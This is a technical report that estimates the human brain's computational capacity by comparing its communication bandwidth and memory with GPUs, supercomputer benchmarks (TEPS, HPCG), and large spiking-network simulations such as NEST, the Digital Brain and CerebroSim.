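In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano justifies applying a machine's ratio to a brain as a default guess. He argues that if two computers are comparable in communication, and nobody can measure how they compare in anything else, the median guess should be that they are comparable in other respects too, because it would be strange to have a strong view about which is better.

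Carlsmith explains the idea with cheesecakes. If we know only that Bob's crusts are about as good as Maria's, our best guess is that they are equally good cooks and that his fillings are about as good as hers. The crust is useful evidence because it reflects the cook's skill, which presumably also went into the filling. Carlsmith contrasts this with knowing only that two computers are both green, which is much weaker evidence because color is unrelated to how well a computer performs.

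This argument gives a median but no range. Bob's filling is equally likely to be better or worse than Maria's, and the difference could be large. The argument also weakens as soon as we learn anything else about the cooks, and we know a lot about both brains and computers.

### The V100 comparison

Christiano compared the brain with a V100 GPU. The chip reads about 1e12 bytes per second from its memory, ten times the brain's estimated short-distance traffic of 1e11. It exchanges 3e11 bytes per second with other chips, 300 times the brain's long-distance traffic of 1e9. Since the V100 communicates more than the brain on both measures, the default guess is that it also computes at least as much, so matching the brain would take no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s.

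Scaling the chip down to the brain's communication bandwidth gives lower figures. A V100 performs about 100 operations for each byte it can read from memory, so 1e11 bytes per second would correspond to 1e13 FLOP/s. It performs about 330 operations for each byte it can exchange with other chips, so 1e9 bytes per second would correspond to 3e11 FLOP/s.

However, a chip running a neural network uses much of its memory bandwidth to read weights, while Christiano's figure for the brain counts only the spikes that neurons send. A conventional simulation with 1e14 synapses would read about 1e14 bytes of weights per second. Matching that bandwidth would take 100 V100s, which together perform 1e16 FLOP/s. The choice between counting weight reads and counting spikes changes the estimate a thousandfold. Weight reads are more like what a chip uses memory bandwidth for, but spikes are closer to what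 uses the brain's energy and space.

The choice between counting bytes and counting spikes also affects whether evolution looks about as skilled as human engineers. A V100 uses 300 watts and a brain about 20. Per watt, the brain sends about 5 billion bytes per second over short distances and the V100 reads about 3.3 billion, so the two look evenly matched. But if we count spikes delivered, the brain is at least 13,000 times as efficient as the H100 cluster that holds the Graph500 record. By the cheesecake analogy, we could then expect evolution to have made computation far more efficient too.

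### Matching memory instead

Carlsmith points out that the comparison should include everything else we know, and comparing memory gives a much higher estimate. A V100 has about 3e10 bytes of memory. If each of the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses stores about one byte, matching them would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together, these chips would perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s, thousands of times Christiano's figure.

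Christiano did consider memory, but for one neighbourhood of neurons at a time. He thought it fair to compare the chip's memory bandwidth with short-distance traffic because a V100's memory is similar to what the synapses within reach of those connections store. The amounts are indeed similar, since ten million neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each have 1e10 to 1e11 synapses, and a V100 has 3e10 bytes.

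But the brain has about 10,000 such neighbourhoods, and the short-distance total of 1e11 bytes per second is for all of them combined. Using one V100 per neighbourhood would take 10,000 chips, which is in the middle of Carlsmith's range. Those chips could read 1e16 bytes per second, 100,000 times the brain's short-distance traffic. A cluster with enough memory therefore has much more bandwidth than the brain appears to use, and it may also have far more arithmetic capacity than it needs.

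Zheng and Meister's estimate of what a person can learn in a lifetime, plus the genome, comes to less than 5 gigabytes. If the synapses hold no more information than that, and a program could use it in compressed form, one V100 would have enough memory.

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone suggests that much of the brain's hardware might be there to store and look up memories, which would make it hard to estimate FLOP/s without considering memory. A conventional computer might also need many extra operations to locate, address and update information that the brain stores where it uses it, so a count of the brain's own operations could underestimate the computing power needed.

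### The same comparison with a 2026 chip

The V100 dates from 2017. Replacing it with Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 graphics processor, gives this comparison:

| Measure | V100 | Rubin | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-distance traffic, bytes per second | 1e12 | 1.9e13 | 1e11 |
| Long-distance traffic, bytes per second | 3e11 | 3e12 | 1e9 |
| Memory, bytes | 3e10 | 2.9e11 | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 1e14 | 4e15 | unknown |
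| 8-bit operations per second | – | 1.75e16 | unknown |

For the chips, the first row is memory bandwidth and the second is the speed of the fast links to other chips. Rubin has about 190 times the brain's short-distance traffic and 3,000 times its long-distance traffic. Since Rubin and the brain are no longer comparable in communication, there is no longer a basis for the default guess that they are comparable in computation. The "or less" version of the guess still works, but it becomes less informative with every generation of chips, as the first row of the next table shows.

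| How the brain's FLOP/s is inferred | V100 | Rubin, 16-bit | Rubin, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One whole chip as an upper limit | 1e14 | 4e15 | 1.75e16 |
| Scaled to short-distance traffic | 1e13 | 2e13 | 9e13 |
| Scaled to long-distance traffic | 3e11 | 1e12 | 6e12 |
| Enough chips to match memory | 3e17 to 3e18 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 6e18 to 6e19 |

Scaling to the brain's traffic is the more stable method. With 16-bit numbers, the short-distance estimate only doubles between 2017 and 2026. Switching to 8-bit numbers also quadruples it, even though the chip and the brain stay the same. The gap between the estimates from matching traffic and matching memory is much larger than either change and has not narrowed.

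### From TEPS to FLOP/s

AI Impacts' estimates, which use traversed edges per second (TEPS), are higher. The group examined eight leading supercomputers and found a mean of 1.7 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 billion, and a median of 1.9 billion. The mean and median equal about 590 and 530 FLOP/s per TEPS. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies the median to the brain's 18 to 640 trillion TEPS and gets 9e15 to 3.4e17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to between 1e16 and 3e17.

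The ratios vary much more among newer machines. The next table divides arithmetic speeds from TOP500 (2026) by scores from Graph 500 and applies each ratio to the brain. For 64-bit arithmetic, it uses speeds measured on the dense benchmark, and for shorter numbers, it uses rated peaks. No dense score is available for the H100 cluster that set the record of 410 trillion TEPS, so its 64-bit speed is estimated from Eagle, a Microsoft system whose roughly 14,400 H100s reached 561 petaflops, or 39 teraflops each.

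| Machine and number format | FLOP/s per TEPS | Brain, low estimate | Brain, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older supercomputers, median | 530 | 9e15 | 3.4e17 |
| 8,192 H100s, 64-bit | 780 | 1.4e16 | 5.0e17 |
| Fugaku, 2025 search score, 64-bit | 2,200 | 3.9e16 | 1.4e18 |
| Fugaku, 2020 search score, 64-bit | 4,300 | 7.7e16 | 2.7e18 |
| Aurora, 64-bit | 15,000 | 2.6e17 | 9.3e18 |
| 8,192 H100s, 16-bit | 20,000 | 3.6e17 | 1.3e19 |
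| 8,192 H100s, 8-bit | 40,000 | 7.2e17 | 2.6e19 |
| Frontier, 64-bit | 46,000 | 8.2e17 | 2.9e19 |

The choice of machine changes the result by a factor of almost 90, more than the 35-fold uncertainty in the brain's TEPS. The machines' ages explain little of this variation. The H100 cluster set its record in late 2025, but its 64-bit ratio is close to that of the older supercomputers, while Frontier's is nearly 60 times as high. Switching the H100 cluster from 64-bit to 8-bit arithmetic raises its ratio about 50-fold without affecting the search.

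Software also changes the ratio a lot. Fugaku's ratio halved between 2020 and 2025 because its search score doubled on the same hardware. Using the later ratio would halve the estimate for the brain. Graph 500 also lists two H100 clusters smaller than the record holder, with 3,328 and 4,096 chips. They achieved about 12 billion and 31 billion TEPS per chip, compared with 50 billion for the record. The cluster that achieved 12 billion used NVIDIA's publicly available graph library, and the other two used custom programs. The ratio for this chip therefore ranges from about 780 to 3,300 FLOP/s per TEPS.

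Skipped edges, by contrast, could make the table's estimates too low. If a search follows only a tenth of the edges counted in its score, the machine has ten times as many FLOP/s for each edge it actually follows, so a like-for-like ratio could raise the estimates by up to a factor of ten.

### Idle arithmetic

A breadth-first search involves almost no arithmetic, so the ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS compares a machine's performance on two different tasks. The ratio mostly reflects how much dense arithmetic the machine's buyers wanted for other work. Frontier's ratio of 46,000 doesn't mean that following an edge requires that many operations.

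One way to reduce this problem is to use a machine's speed on the sparse benchmark, HPCG, instead. Dividing each machine's HPCG score by its Graph500 score gives about 78 FLOP/s per TEPS for Fugaku and 480 for Frontier. These ratios differ by a factor of six, rather than 21.

With the sparse ratios, the brain's estimated computing power falls to between 1.4e15 and 5e16 FLOP/s using Fugaku, and between 9e15 and 3e17 FLOP/s using Frontier. The sparse ratios seem more suitable than the dense ones because they exclude arithmetic capacity that would go unused on a network as sparse as the brain's. But they come from only two machines, and HPCG's equations come from physics problems with a far more regular structure than the brain's wiring.

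### Production functions

A machine's ratio also depends on what its designers were trying to achieve. In a more ambitious version of the argument, Christiano tries to account for this with a production function, an equation relating performance to the resources used for communication and computation. If we knew how much each adds to performance, we could ask which combinations an efficient brain might have.

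As a starting point, Christiano suggests logarithmic returns, where each doubling of an input adds the same amount to performance:

performance = log(communication) + log(computation)

Suppose a fraction s of the energy goes to communication and the rest to computation, and the amount of each is proportional to the energy it gets. Performance is then log(s) + log(1 − s) plus a constant, and it is highest when s is one half. The energy needed to move one bit or perform one operation affects only the constant, so an equal split is best even if one of these takes a hundred times as much energy as the other.

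The equal split comes partly from giving the two terms equal weight. If communication had three times the weight of computation, its best share would be 75%. But Christiano argues that an equal split is reasonable for a wide range of production functions when the two activities complement each other. Devoting half of the resources to communication will probably provide at least half of the value it can offer. Cutting communication's share to a quarter would raise computation's share only from 50% to 75%.

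This holds even when the activities cannot replace each other. In the earlier example of a machine that needs one operation for every bit it moves, the best design uses 70% of its energy for communication and moves ten bits per second. An equal split moves 7.1 bits per second, or 71% of the maximum. As long as returns don't increase with scale, an equal split achieves at least half of the maximum performance.

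The energy budgets for the cortex are roughly compatible with an equal split between communication and computation. Communication takes about 23% of the cortex's energy and computation about 37%, if communication means sending signals as far as the synapse and computation means the currents in receiving neurons. Moving this boundary would change the shares greatly, so the budgets are only weak evidence for an equal split.

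An equal split still doesn't determine the brain's FLOP/s, because we also need to know how much energy one operation takes. Suppose the brain uses 10 of its 20 watts for computation. If a V100 uses half of its 300 watts for arithmetic, each operation takes 1.5 picojoules, and 10 watts would support 7e12 FLOP/s at that efficiency. But cells might compute far more efficiently. Christiano is confident only that the equivalent of one FLOP takes the brain at least ten molecules of ATP. Carlsmith puts the brain's supply at no more than about 1e20 molecules per second, so half of it could support up to 5e18 FLOP/s, about 700,000 times the figure based on the V100.

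A production function is more useful for ruling out lopsided designs. Carlsmith considers a brain that performs the equivalent of 1e20 FLOP/s but has only as much communication as Christiano estimates. Evolution would apparently have done better to move some resources from computation to communication. For example, if computation took 99% of the energy and communication 1%, moving one percentage point would double communication and reduce computation by only about 1%. This objection fails if cells can do all that computation with very few resources, because there would then be little to move.

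### Can more communication replace computation?

Even if the brain computes far more than its traffic suggests, a computer might match its performance with less computation and more communication, because logarithmic returns make performance depend on the product of the two. Suppose the brain moves 1e11 bytes per second over short distances and performs 1e17 FLOP/s. A Rubin chip has about 190 times the bandwidth, so it would need only about 5e14 FLOP/s to match the brain's product. The chip can perform eight times that many with 16-bit numbers.

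If the job needs communication and computation in fixed proportions, the extra bandwidth is useless and the computer still needs all 1e17 FLOP/s, or 25 Rubin chips. The formula also can't hold over an unlimited range, because it implies that a machine with a billion times the brain's bandwidth would need only 1e8 FLOP/s, less than an ordinary phone provides.

Any single computer program comes closer to needing arithmetic and memory bandwidth in fixed proportions. The roofline model caps a program's speed at the lower of the limits set by these two resources, so raising the higher limit has no effect. According to *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels?* (2025), even NVIDIA's special units for fast matrix arithmetic do not help programs limited by memory bandwidth.

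A mixture of programs behaves more as Christiano assumes. If a computer spends one second on a task limited by bandwidth and another on a task limited by arithmetic, doubling the bandwidth reduces the total from 2 seconds to 1.5, and doubling it again reduces it only to 1.25. Further increases help less and less, and can never bring the total below one second. A brain does many tasks, so extra communication could probably make up for some missing computation, though not for a shortage of several orders of magnitude. Christiano expects a realistic model to be much messier, because communication and computation aren't really separate categories.

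### Different tasks, different ratios

Engineers have not settled on one best ratio, even for running language models. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that the memory on a Groq chip holds only a few hundred megabytes but delivers about 80 terabytes per second. That is 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips, finds that Groq's design provides only 11% as much arithmetic per square millimetre as an H100.

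If a Groq chip and an H100 are about the same size, the Groq chip performs well over 100 times fewer operations per byte of memory bandwidth. Scaling an H100 to the brain's short-distance traffic gives about 3e13 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and scaling a Groq chip gives less than 3e11. Scaling to the brain's memory instead would make the Groq estimate the higher one, because storing even 1e14 bytes would take hundreds of thousands of Groq chips. Both chips run the same kind of neural network, so the difference comes from which part of the work their designers wanted to speed up.

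Standard graphics processors may be poor guides too, because they have far more arithmetic capacity than they can use when generating text for a few users. *FengHuang* (2025) finds that this mismatch has grown over successive generations of chips. If the brain's tasks resemble text generation more than training, a ratio taken from these processors gives too high an estimate for the brain.

### Ratios that drift

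Ratios also change over the years. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports that arithmetic speed per unit of memory bandwidth has grown by 7.3% per year for 64-bit numbers and 21.8% for 32-bit numbers. At those rates, the first ratio doubles in ten years and the second grows about sevenfold. If the estimate of the brain's computing power were updated each year with the latest ratio, it would grow at the same rate, even if nothing new were learned about brains.

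Christiano notes that traditional processors did less computation per unit of communication than the graphics processors now used for AI, so their ratios would imply very little computation in the brain. Their ratios were low partly because software is easier to write when a program can use anything in memory and its author doesn't have to plan how data moves or how to divide the work. The brain evolved without programmers, so this is a poor reason to expect it to have a low ratio.

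The recent rise has a cause that doesn't apply to brains either. An A100 performs about 200 16-bit operations per byte, and *FastGRPO* (2025) puts newer chips above 500 when they use shorter numbers and skip some zeros. The paper attributes the trend partly to external memory, whose bandwidth is hard to increase because of signal quality, power delivery and heat. Designers therefore add arithmetic, which is easier, and programmers try to reuse each byte more often. A high ratio can thus reflect the difficulty of adding bandwidth rather than the task's need for more arithmetic.

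### What evolution could make cheaply

Lennie's figures allow a rough comparison between the energy needed to send a signal and the energy needed to use it. Carrying a spike along the axon takes 33% of the spike's total energy. At 10 bits per spike, that is 3.3% per bit. Currents in the receiving neurons take 52%, spread over an average of 17,500 synapses, or about 0.003% per synapse. Sending one bit therefore takes roughly 1,100 times as much energy as applying the spike at one synapse. On a Rubin chip, reading one bit from memory takes only about 20 times as much energy as one 8-bit operation.

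If a spike carries 10 bits and its effect at one synapse counts as one operation, computation takes about 50 times less energy, relative to communication, in the cortex than on the chip. An efficient brain would then do more computation per bit sent than an efficient chip does, so applying the chip's ratio to the brain would underestimate the brain's computation. At 2 bits per spike, the difference grows to about 250-fold. It is larger still if a spike's effect at one synapse is equivalent to many operations, as Marblestone thinks likely.

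## Simulation experiments: large spiking networks on supercomputers

Simulations of spiking networks are more direct evidence than Graph500 scores or language models of what a computer needs to handle the brain's traffic, because they deliver spikes to synapses. The largest simulations now have as many neurons as a human brain. In most simulations with simple model neurons, moving data takes more time than arithmetic. Reading synapses from memory is usually the slowest step when each processor simulates many neurons, but exchanging messages becomes the slowest step when researchers spread the same network over more processors to speed it up.

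### One cycle of a simulation

Most large simulations use very simple model neurons. A "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron is little more than a voltage that drifts toward a resting value between incoming spikes and resets when the neuron fires. Updating it takes only a few arithmetic operations per time step.

NEST, a widely used open-source simulator, divides the neurons among a supercomputer's nodes and then repeats a cycle that Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, describe:

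1. **Update.** Each node advances the voltages of its own neurons, usually in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and records which ones spiked.
2. **Exchange.** The nodes send one another their new spikes.
3. **Deliver.** For each arriving spike, the node looks up the synapses that the spike reaches. It reads each synapse's weight and delay, then adds the weight to the target neuron's input buffer, in the slot for the time step when the spike should take effect.

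NEST stores each synapse on the node that holds its target neuron, so a message only has to identify the neuron that spiked. *Gaussian and exponential lateral connectivity on distributed spiking neural network simulation* (Pastorelli, Paolucci and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that works in a similar way. Each process (a running copy of the program with its own memory) copies a spike for its synapses only after the spike arrives, which reduces the number of messages.

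This saving disappears in very large networks. Jordan, Ippen and colleagues (2018), in *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code*, calculated how a neuron's 10,000 synapses are distributed across processes when its targets are random. With fewer than about 1,000 processes, most neurons have several targets on every process, but with more than 10,000, a randomly chosen process most likely has none of a given neuron's targets.

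Earlier versions of NEST sent every spike to every node, and each node then had to check whether it held any of the spike's targets. Jordan and colleagues changed NEST to send spikes only to the nodes that held their targets. On all 28,672 nodes of JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer, this cut the simulation time by more than 55%.

### How the shortest delay sets the deadline

If the shortest delay between neurons in a network is 1.5 milliseconds, a spike on one node can't affect neurons on another for at least that long. Each node can therefore run 15 steps of 0.1 milliseconds before exchanging spikes with the other nodes. Simulating one second of activity then takes 667 exchanges, compared with 10,000 if the shortest delay were 0.1 milliseconds.

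To run in real time, the computer has to complete each cycle within the shortest delay. In Jordan and colleagues' tests, which used a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, communication took only a small part of the total time. They warn that communication could matter much more with delays near 0.1 milliseconds.

A single short connection can set this deadline for the whole network, even if most connections are far slower. In *OACM*, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoid waiting by having each node continue without the latest spikes and save its neurons' recent states. If a spike arrives late, the node returns the affected neuron to an earlier state and recalculates what it should have done. If the neuron spiked when it should not have, the node sends an "anti-spike" to cancel that spike.

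In a simulation of a marmoset's brain on up to 174 nodes, this method and improved message handling made an already fast simulator run up to 1.4 times as fast. At 1.4 times the speed, a run takes 29% less time, so messages and waiting must have taken at least 29% of the original time.

### Making a simulation larger or faster

Researchers test simulators in two ways:

- **Weak scaling:** They add nodes and enlarge the network in proportion, so each node has the same amount of work. In the ideal case, the running time stays the same.
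- **Strong scaling:** They add nodes but keep the network the same size, so each node has less work. In the ideal case, twice as many nodes take half as long.

Efficiency is the speed-up achieved as a share of the ideal. If four times as many nodes run the same network three times as fast, strong-scaling efficiency is 75%.

Weak scaling shows whether a larger machine could simulate a whole brain at all. Strong scaling better indicates whether it could do so in real time, because more hardware can speed up a given network only by giving each node less work. Each node then also has less computation to do while messages are in transit.

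### From part of a cortex to a whole brain

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the largest simulations up to that time, including one on the K computer described in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014). The table adds three newer simulations. Slowdown is the number of seconds of computing per second of simulated activity. The last column, calculated for this report, is the number of synapses times the average firing rate, divided by the slowdown.

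| Year | Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Slowdown | Spike deliveries per second of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | IBM, based on cat cortex | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Blue Gene/P, 147,456 processors | 643 × average firing rate | 14 billion |
| 2012 | IBM, Compass | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Blue Gene/Q | 388 | 330 billion |
| 2014 | NEST | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 2,482 | – |
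| 2019 | Network wired by distance | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 | 300 billion |
| 2024 | Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | 5 to 12 trillion |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | – | – |
| 2026 | CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | – | – |

The number of neurons is a poor measure of progress. IBM used Compass, its simulator for networks of TrueNorth chips, to simulate 35 times as many neurons as the 2014 run on the K computer, but with only about 250 synapses per neuron, compared with about 6,000 in the K computer's network. The mouse simulation had far fewer neurons, but they were far more detailed.

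### The Digital Brain

In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) based the Digital Brain on scans of one of the researchers. The number of neurons in each 3-millimetre cube of the model depends on how much grey matter the scans showed there, and the chance that two cubes connect depends on the fibre paths between them. The individual synapses are random. The model runs in steps of one millisecond and leaves out transmission delays.

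A GPU first updates its neurons and sends their spikes. While waiting for spikes from other GPUs, it computes the effects of spikes between its own neurons. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) explains how to assign neurons to GPUs and how to route spikes between GPUs in two stages. Together, these methods cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half in the full model.

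The simulation ran 65 times slower than real time when neurons fired about 7 times per second, and 119 times slower when they fired about 30 times per second. The firing rate more than quadrupled, but the running time rose by only 83%. A straight line through these timings suggests that the simulation would run about 50 times slower than real time even if the neurons hardly fired. Lowering the firing rate to 0.2 spikes per second, close to what Lennie's energy calculation allows for the cortex, would therefore still leave the simulation far slower than real time.

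In the fastest case, the simulation made about 12 trillion deliveries per second, two-thirds of AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain. The true figure may be half that, because the connections per neuron that Lu and colleagues list add up to only about 24 trillion synapses. Either way, the number of deliveries is a poor measure of this simulation's speed, because at lower firing rates it spends most of its time on work that doesn't depend on the number of spikes.

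Lu and colleagues conclude that memory access and communication limit the simulation more than computation does. The fixed part of the running time is compatible with this, since it probably includes reading the state of every neuron and waiting for messages at each step. But it also includes the arithmetic of updating 86 billion neurons, and we can't tell from the timings alone how much each contributes.

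### CerebroSim

In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated the largest network in the table. Like the Digital Brain, it has 86 billion neurons, but it has twice as many synapses and gives each one a transmission delay. On 18,432 nodes of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, the simulation sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of those nodes' peak and close to LineShine's score on the sparse benchmark HPCG. Computing took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds in the weak-scaling tests. Feng and colleagues do not state how much brain activity this covered, so the slowdown can't be calculated.

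The simulation ran as 294,912 processes, each of which had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages that averaged 357 bytes. Links between a supercomputer's nodes usually approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, because each packet has a fixed overhead. Feng and colleagues calculate that 357-byte messages sent separately would use about 4.4% of a link's bandwidth.

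CerebroSim therefore combines messages going in the same direction. In the arrangement that worked best, the software treats the processes as points in a three-dimensional grid, and each one sends messages directly only to those in line with it. For example, a grid of 64 × 64 × 72 would hold all 294,912 processes. Each would have 197 direct partners, and any spike could reach its destination in at most three hops. Some data crosses the network several times, but in far fewer and larger packets.

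The method also makes use of the connection delays, which average 76 time steps in this model, because a delayed spike doesn't have to arrive immediately. CerebroSim first sends the spikes due in the current step, then uses spare network capacity to send others early. The receiving process holds the early spikes until they are due. Most of the communication can then take place while the processors are computing.

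This delay-aware broadcasting made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than a version that used standard group communication. The standard version sent all spikes to all processes, so each process had to discard many spikes it didn't need. Part of the gain therefore came from less sorting within nodes rather than faster communication between them.

The weak-scaling test increased the machine from 144 nodes to 18,432, or 128-fold. Arithmetic speed rose 116-fold, which gives an efficiency of 91%. Including the time needed to set up and finish the run lowers it to 77%. The strong-scaling tests used a whole brain, half a brain and a quarter of a brain:

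| Network | Nodes at start | Nodes at end | Neurons per node at end | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-brain | 576 | 9,216 | 2.3 million | 90% |
| Half-brain | 2,304 | 9,216 | 4.7 million | 93% |
| Half-brain | 2,304 | 18,432 | 2.3 million | 71% |
| Whole brain | 4,608 | 18,432 | 4.7 million | 94% |

Doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the half-brain simulation only about 1.5 times as fast, because there was no longer enough computation to hide the communication. The problem appeared only when a small workload per node was combined with a very large number of nodes. The quarter-brain simulation ended with equally few neurons per node, on half as many nodes, and still scaled well.

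A real-time simulation would need that combination unless individual nodes became much faster. The 94% figure for the whole brain is therefore good evidence that LineShine can handle a network of this size, but weaker evidence that a larger version of the machine could simulate it much faster.

### Delivery within a node

After a spike reaches a node over the computer network, the node still has to find the spike's target synapses, which often takes longer than the transfer. Pronold and colleagues measured how long each part of a NEST simulation took, using networks in which each neuron had 11,250 incoming synapses and fired about 7.6 times per second. In small networks, delivering spikes to their synapses took 70% to 80% of the simulation time. On one supercomputer, JURECA, delivery's share fell below half beyond 512 processes because communication took longer.

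The absolute time spent on delivery also rose almost fourfold between 2 and 512 processes, even though each process had the same number of synapses and delivered the same number of spikes. The slowdown comes from how NEST arranges synapses in memory. It stores the synapses that receive spikes from the same neuron next to one another, so a processor can read them in one run. As the network grows, a neuron's synapses spread over more processes, and each run gets shorter.

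Pronold and colleagues give a formula for this. Each process divides its work among 12 threads, or parallel streams of instructions. If a thread has S synapses and the whole network has N neurons, those synapses receive spikes from about

N × (1 − e^(−S/N))

different neurons. Dividing S by this number gives the average length of a run. In the JURECA tests, each thread had about 117 million synapses:

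| Processes | Neurons in the network | Average synapses per run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 | 469 |
| 32 | 4 million | 29 |
| 512 | 64 million | 2.2 |
| 16,384 | 2 billion | 1.03 |

In the largest of these networks, almost every spike delivery requires a separate access to an unpredictable location in memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. The target neurons are scattered in memory too, so adding the synaptic weight to the right input buffer requires another unpredictable access, even in small networks.

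Some of the delay came from the original program, in which every thread read all the spikes that arrived at its process and ignored those meant for other threads. Pronold and colleagues sorted the spikes by thread first. Together with some smaller changes, this halved the number of instructions for delivery and cut total simulation time by up to 40%. In large networks, however, the average instruction then took longer, which suggests that waiting for memory had become a larger part of the problem.

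In a companion paper with the same main title, Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the effect of this waiting by having the processor request data early and work on several spikes in overlapping stages. These changes cut simulation time by up to another 50%. The paper cites a mathematical model of simulation performance whose developers had expected such techniques to be ineffective. CerebroSim also requests synapses in advance, and Feng and colleagues likewise describe spike delivery as mainly limited by memory.

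### Which limit applies at which scale

Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, write that communication between nodes is the main bottleneck in large distributed simulations of simple neurons. Pronold and colleagues, however, had found that spike delivery usually took the largest share of simulation time, and the JUQUEEN tests showed the same even on tens of thousands of nodes.

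The findings can be reconciled because the bottleneck depends on the workload and the software as well as the number of nodes. In the JUQUEEN tests, synaptic weights changed during the simulation. NEST includes the time spent updating them in delivery time, so communication made up a smaller share of the total. Speeding up delivery has the opposite effect. If delivery takes 70 seconds out of 100 and communication takes 20, halving the delivery time raises communication's share from 20% to 31%, even though communication still takes 20 seconds. Pronold and colleagues expected delays between nodes to be the next limit.

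Small differences between such measurements also deserve some caution. Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues report in *Continuous benchmarking* (2026) that researchers testing NEST sometimes got significantly different results from supposedly identical specifications. In some cases it took months to find the cause.

The measurements suggest that memory is the main limit when each node holds a large part of the network, including in some very large simulations. Communication between nodes becomes the main limit when there are many nodes and each has too little computation to hide the time spent communicating. Simulating a larger brain therefore mostly requires more memory and faster access to it, while speeding up the simulation requires shorter delays between nodes.

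In both cases, latency often matters more than bandwidth. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) found that latency dominated the time spent exchanging spikes in networks small enough to run in real time or close to it. Golosio and colleagues simulated a square millimetre of each of 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex on 32 V100 GPUs, with one area per GPU. The network had 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. It was about 20,000 times smaller than the Digital Brain, but ran about 15 times slower than real time.

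Memory bandwidth can't explain this. Golosio and colleagues estimate that a patch of cortex of this size can produce about a billion spike deliveries per second. At a generous 100 bytes each, these would require 1e11 bytes per second, a tenth of what a V100 can read. At 15 times slower than real time, deliveries would use less than 1% of the GPU's bandwidth.

### The brain's wiring or the wrong machine?

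LineShine's specifications suggest that the volume of the brain's traffic isn't what limits simulations. If each of CerebroSim's 100 trillion synapses receives one spike per second, and each delivery needs 8 bytes of network traffic not shared with other synapses, the total is 8e14 bytes per second. The 18,432 nodes can together send about 3.7e15 bytes per second, which is enough even if all the data makes three hops. If each delivery also needs 100 bytes of memory traffic, that total is 1e16 bytes per second, and the nodes' fast memory can deliver about 1.5e17.

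In theory, LineShine has enough bandwidth to deliver a human brain's spikes in real time at this firing rate. But it would have to move them in tiny pieces to and from scattered places, with a deadline every time step, while supercomputers are designed for work such as multiplying large matrices, in which data moves in long, predictable blocks. Busy regions would also need more bandwidth than average, and the fast memory is probably too small to store every synapse in full.

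A brain avoids most of this overhead. It stores its weights at the synapses, and its axons lead only to their own targets, so a spike needs no address or packet. Its neurons also don't stop every millisecond to wait for the others. The bottlenecks in these simulations, like those in AI hardware, are therefore weak evidence that communication limits the brain itself.

Still, the brain's wiring makes simulation harder. In many simulations of physical systems, each point affects only its neighbours, so each node exchanges data with only a few others. But about half of a cortical neuron's connections come from distant areas, according to figures that Jordan and colleagues cite. Any machine with fewer wires than the brain has axons, even a chip designed specifically for spikes, must send spikes over shared wires, which requires addresses and risks congestion.

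The organisation of the brain's long-distance connections helps somewhat to limit communication. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* pointed out that the brain's hierarchical structure could limit how many nodes need to exchange spikes. NEST's usual test network has random connections, which Jordan and colleagues call a worst case. In CerebroSim, whose connections are based on brain scans, a process sends spikes to only about 6% of the others on average.

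Power consumption is another reason to doubt that general-purpose supercomputers suit this work. *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex* cites an estimate that the full-scale, real-time simulation IBM's researchers had in mind in 2009 would draw about 10 gigawatts, some 500 million times as much as a brain. Newer machines are much more efficient, but the gap to close is huge.

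### What the models leave out

Some of the ways around the memory limit work only because the simulated brains are simple. CerebroSim can regenerate a synapse's target, weight and delay with a random number generator whenever a spike arrives, instead of storing them. In a test on 144 nodes, storing a more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the original, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 22%. Feng and colleagues report that this had a negligible effect on running time, so the simulation can save memory by using computing capacity that would otherwise be idle.

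This is an example of computation replacing communication, as in Christiano's production function. But it requires synapses that are random and never change. Learning gives a brain particular weights that no short formula is known to reproduce, so the computer would have to store them and update them as the simulated brain learned. Neither CerebroSim nor the Digital Brain includes learning.

The balance between computation and communication also depends on how detailed each model neuron is. The mouse simulation on Fugaku had about 62 neurons per node, compared with 4.7 million in CerebroSim's whole-brain simulation, and it performed nearly 3,000 times as much arithmetic per neuron in each second of computing. Golosio and colleagues contrast such detailed models, where solving each neuron's equations is a large part of the work, with simple ones, where exchanging spikes is the main problem.

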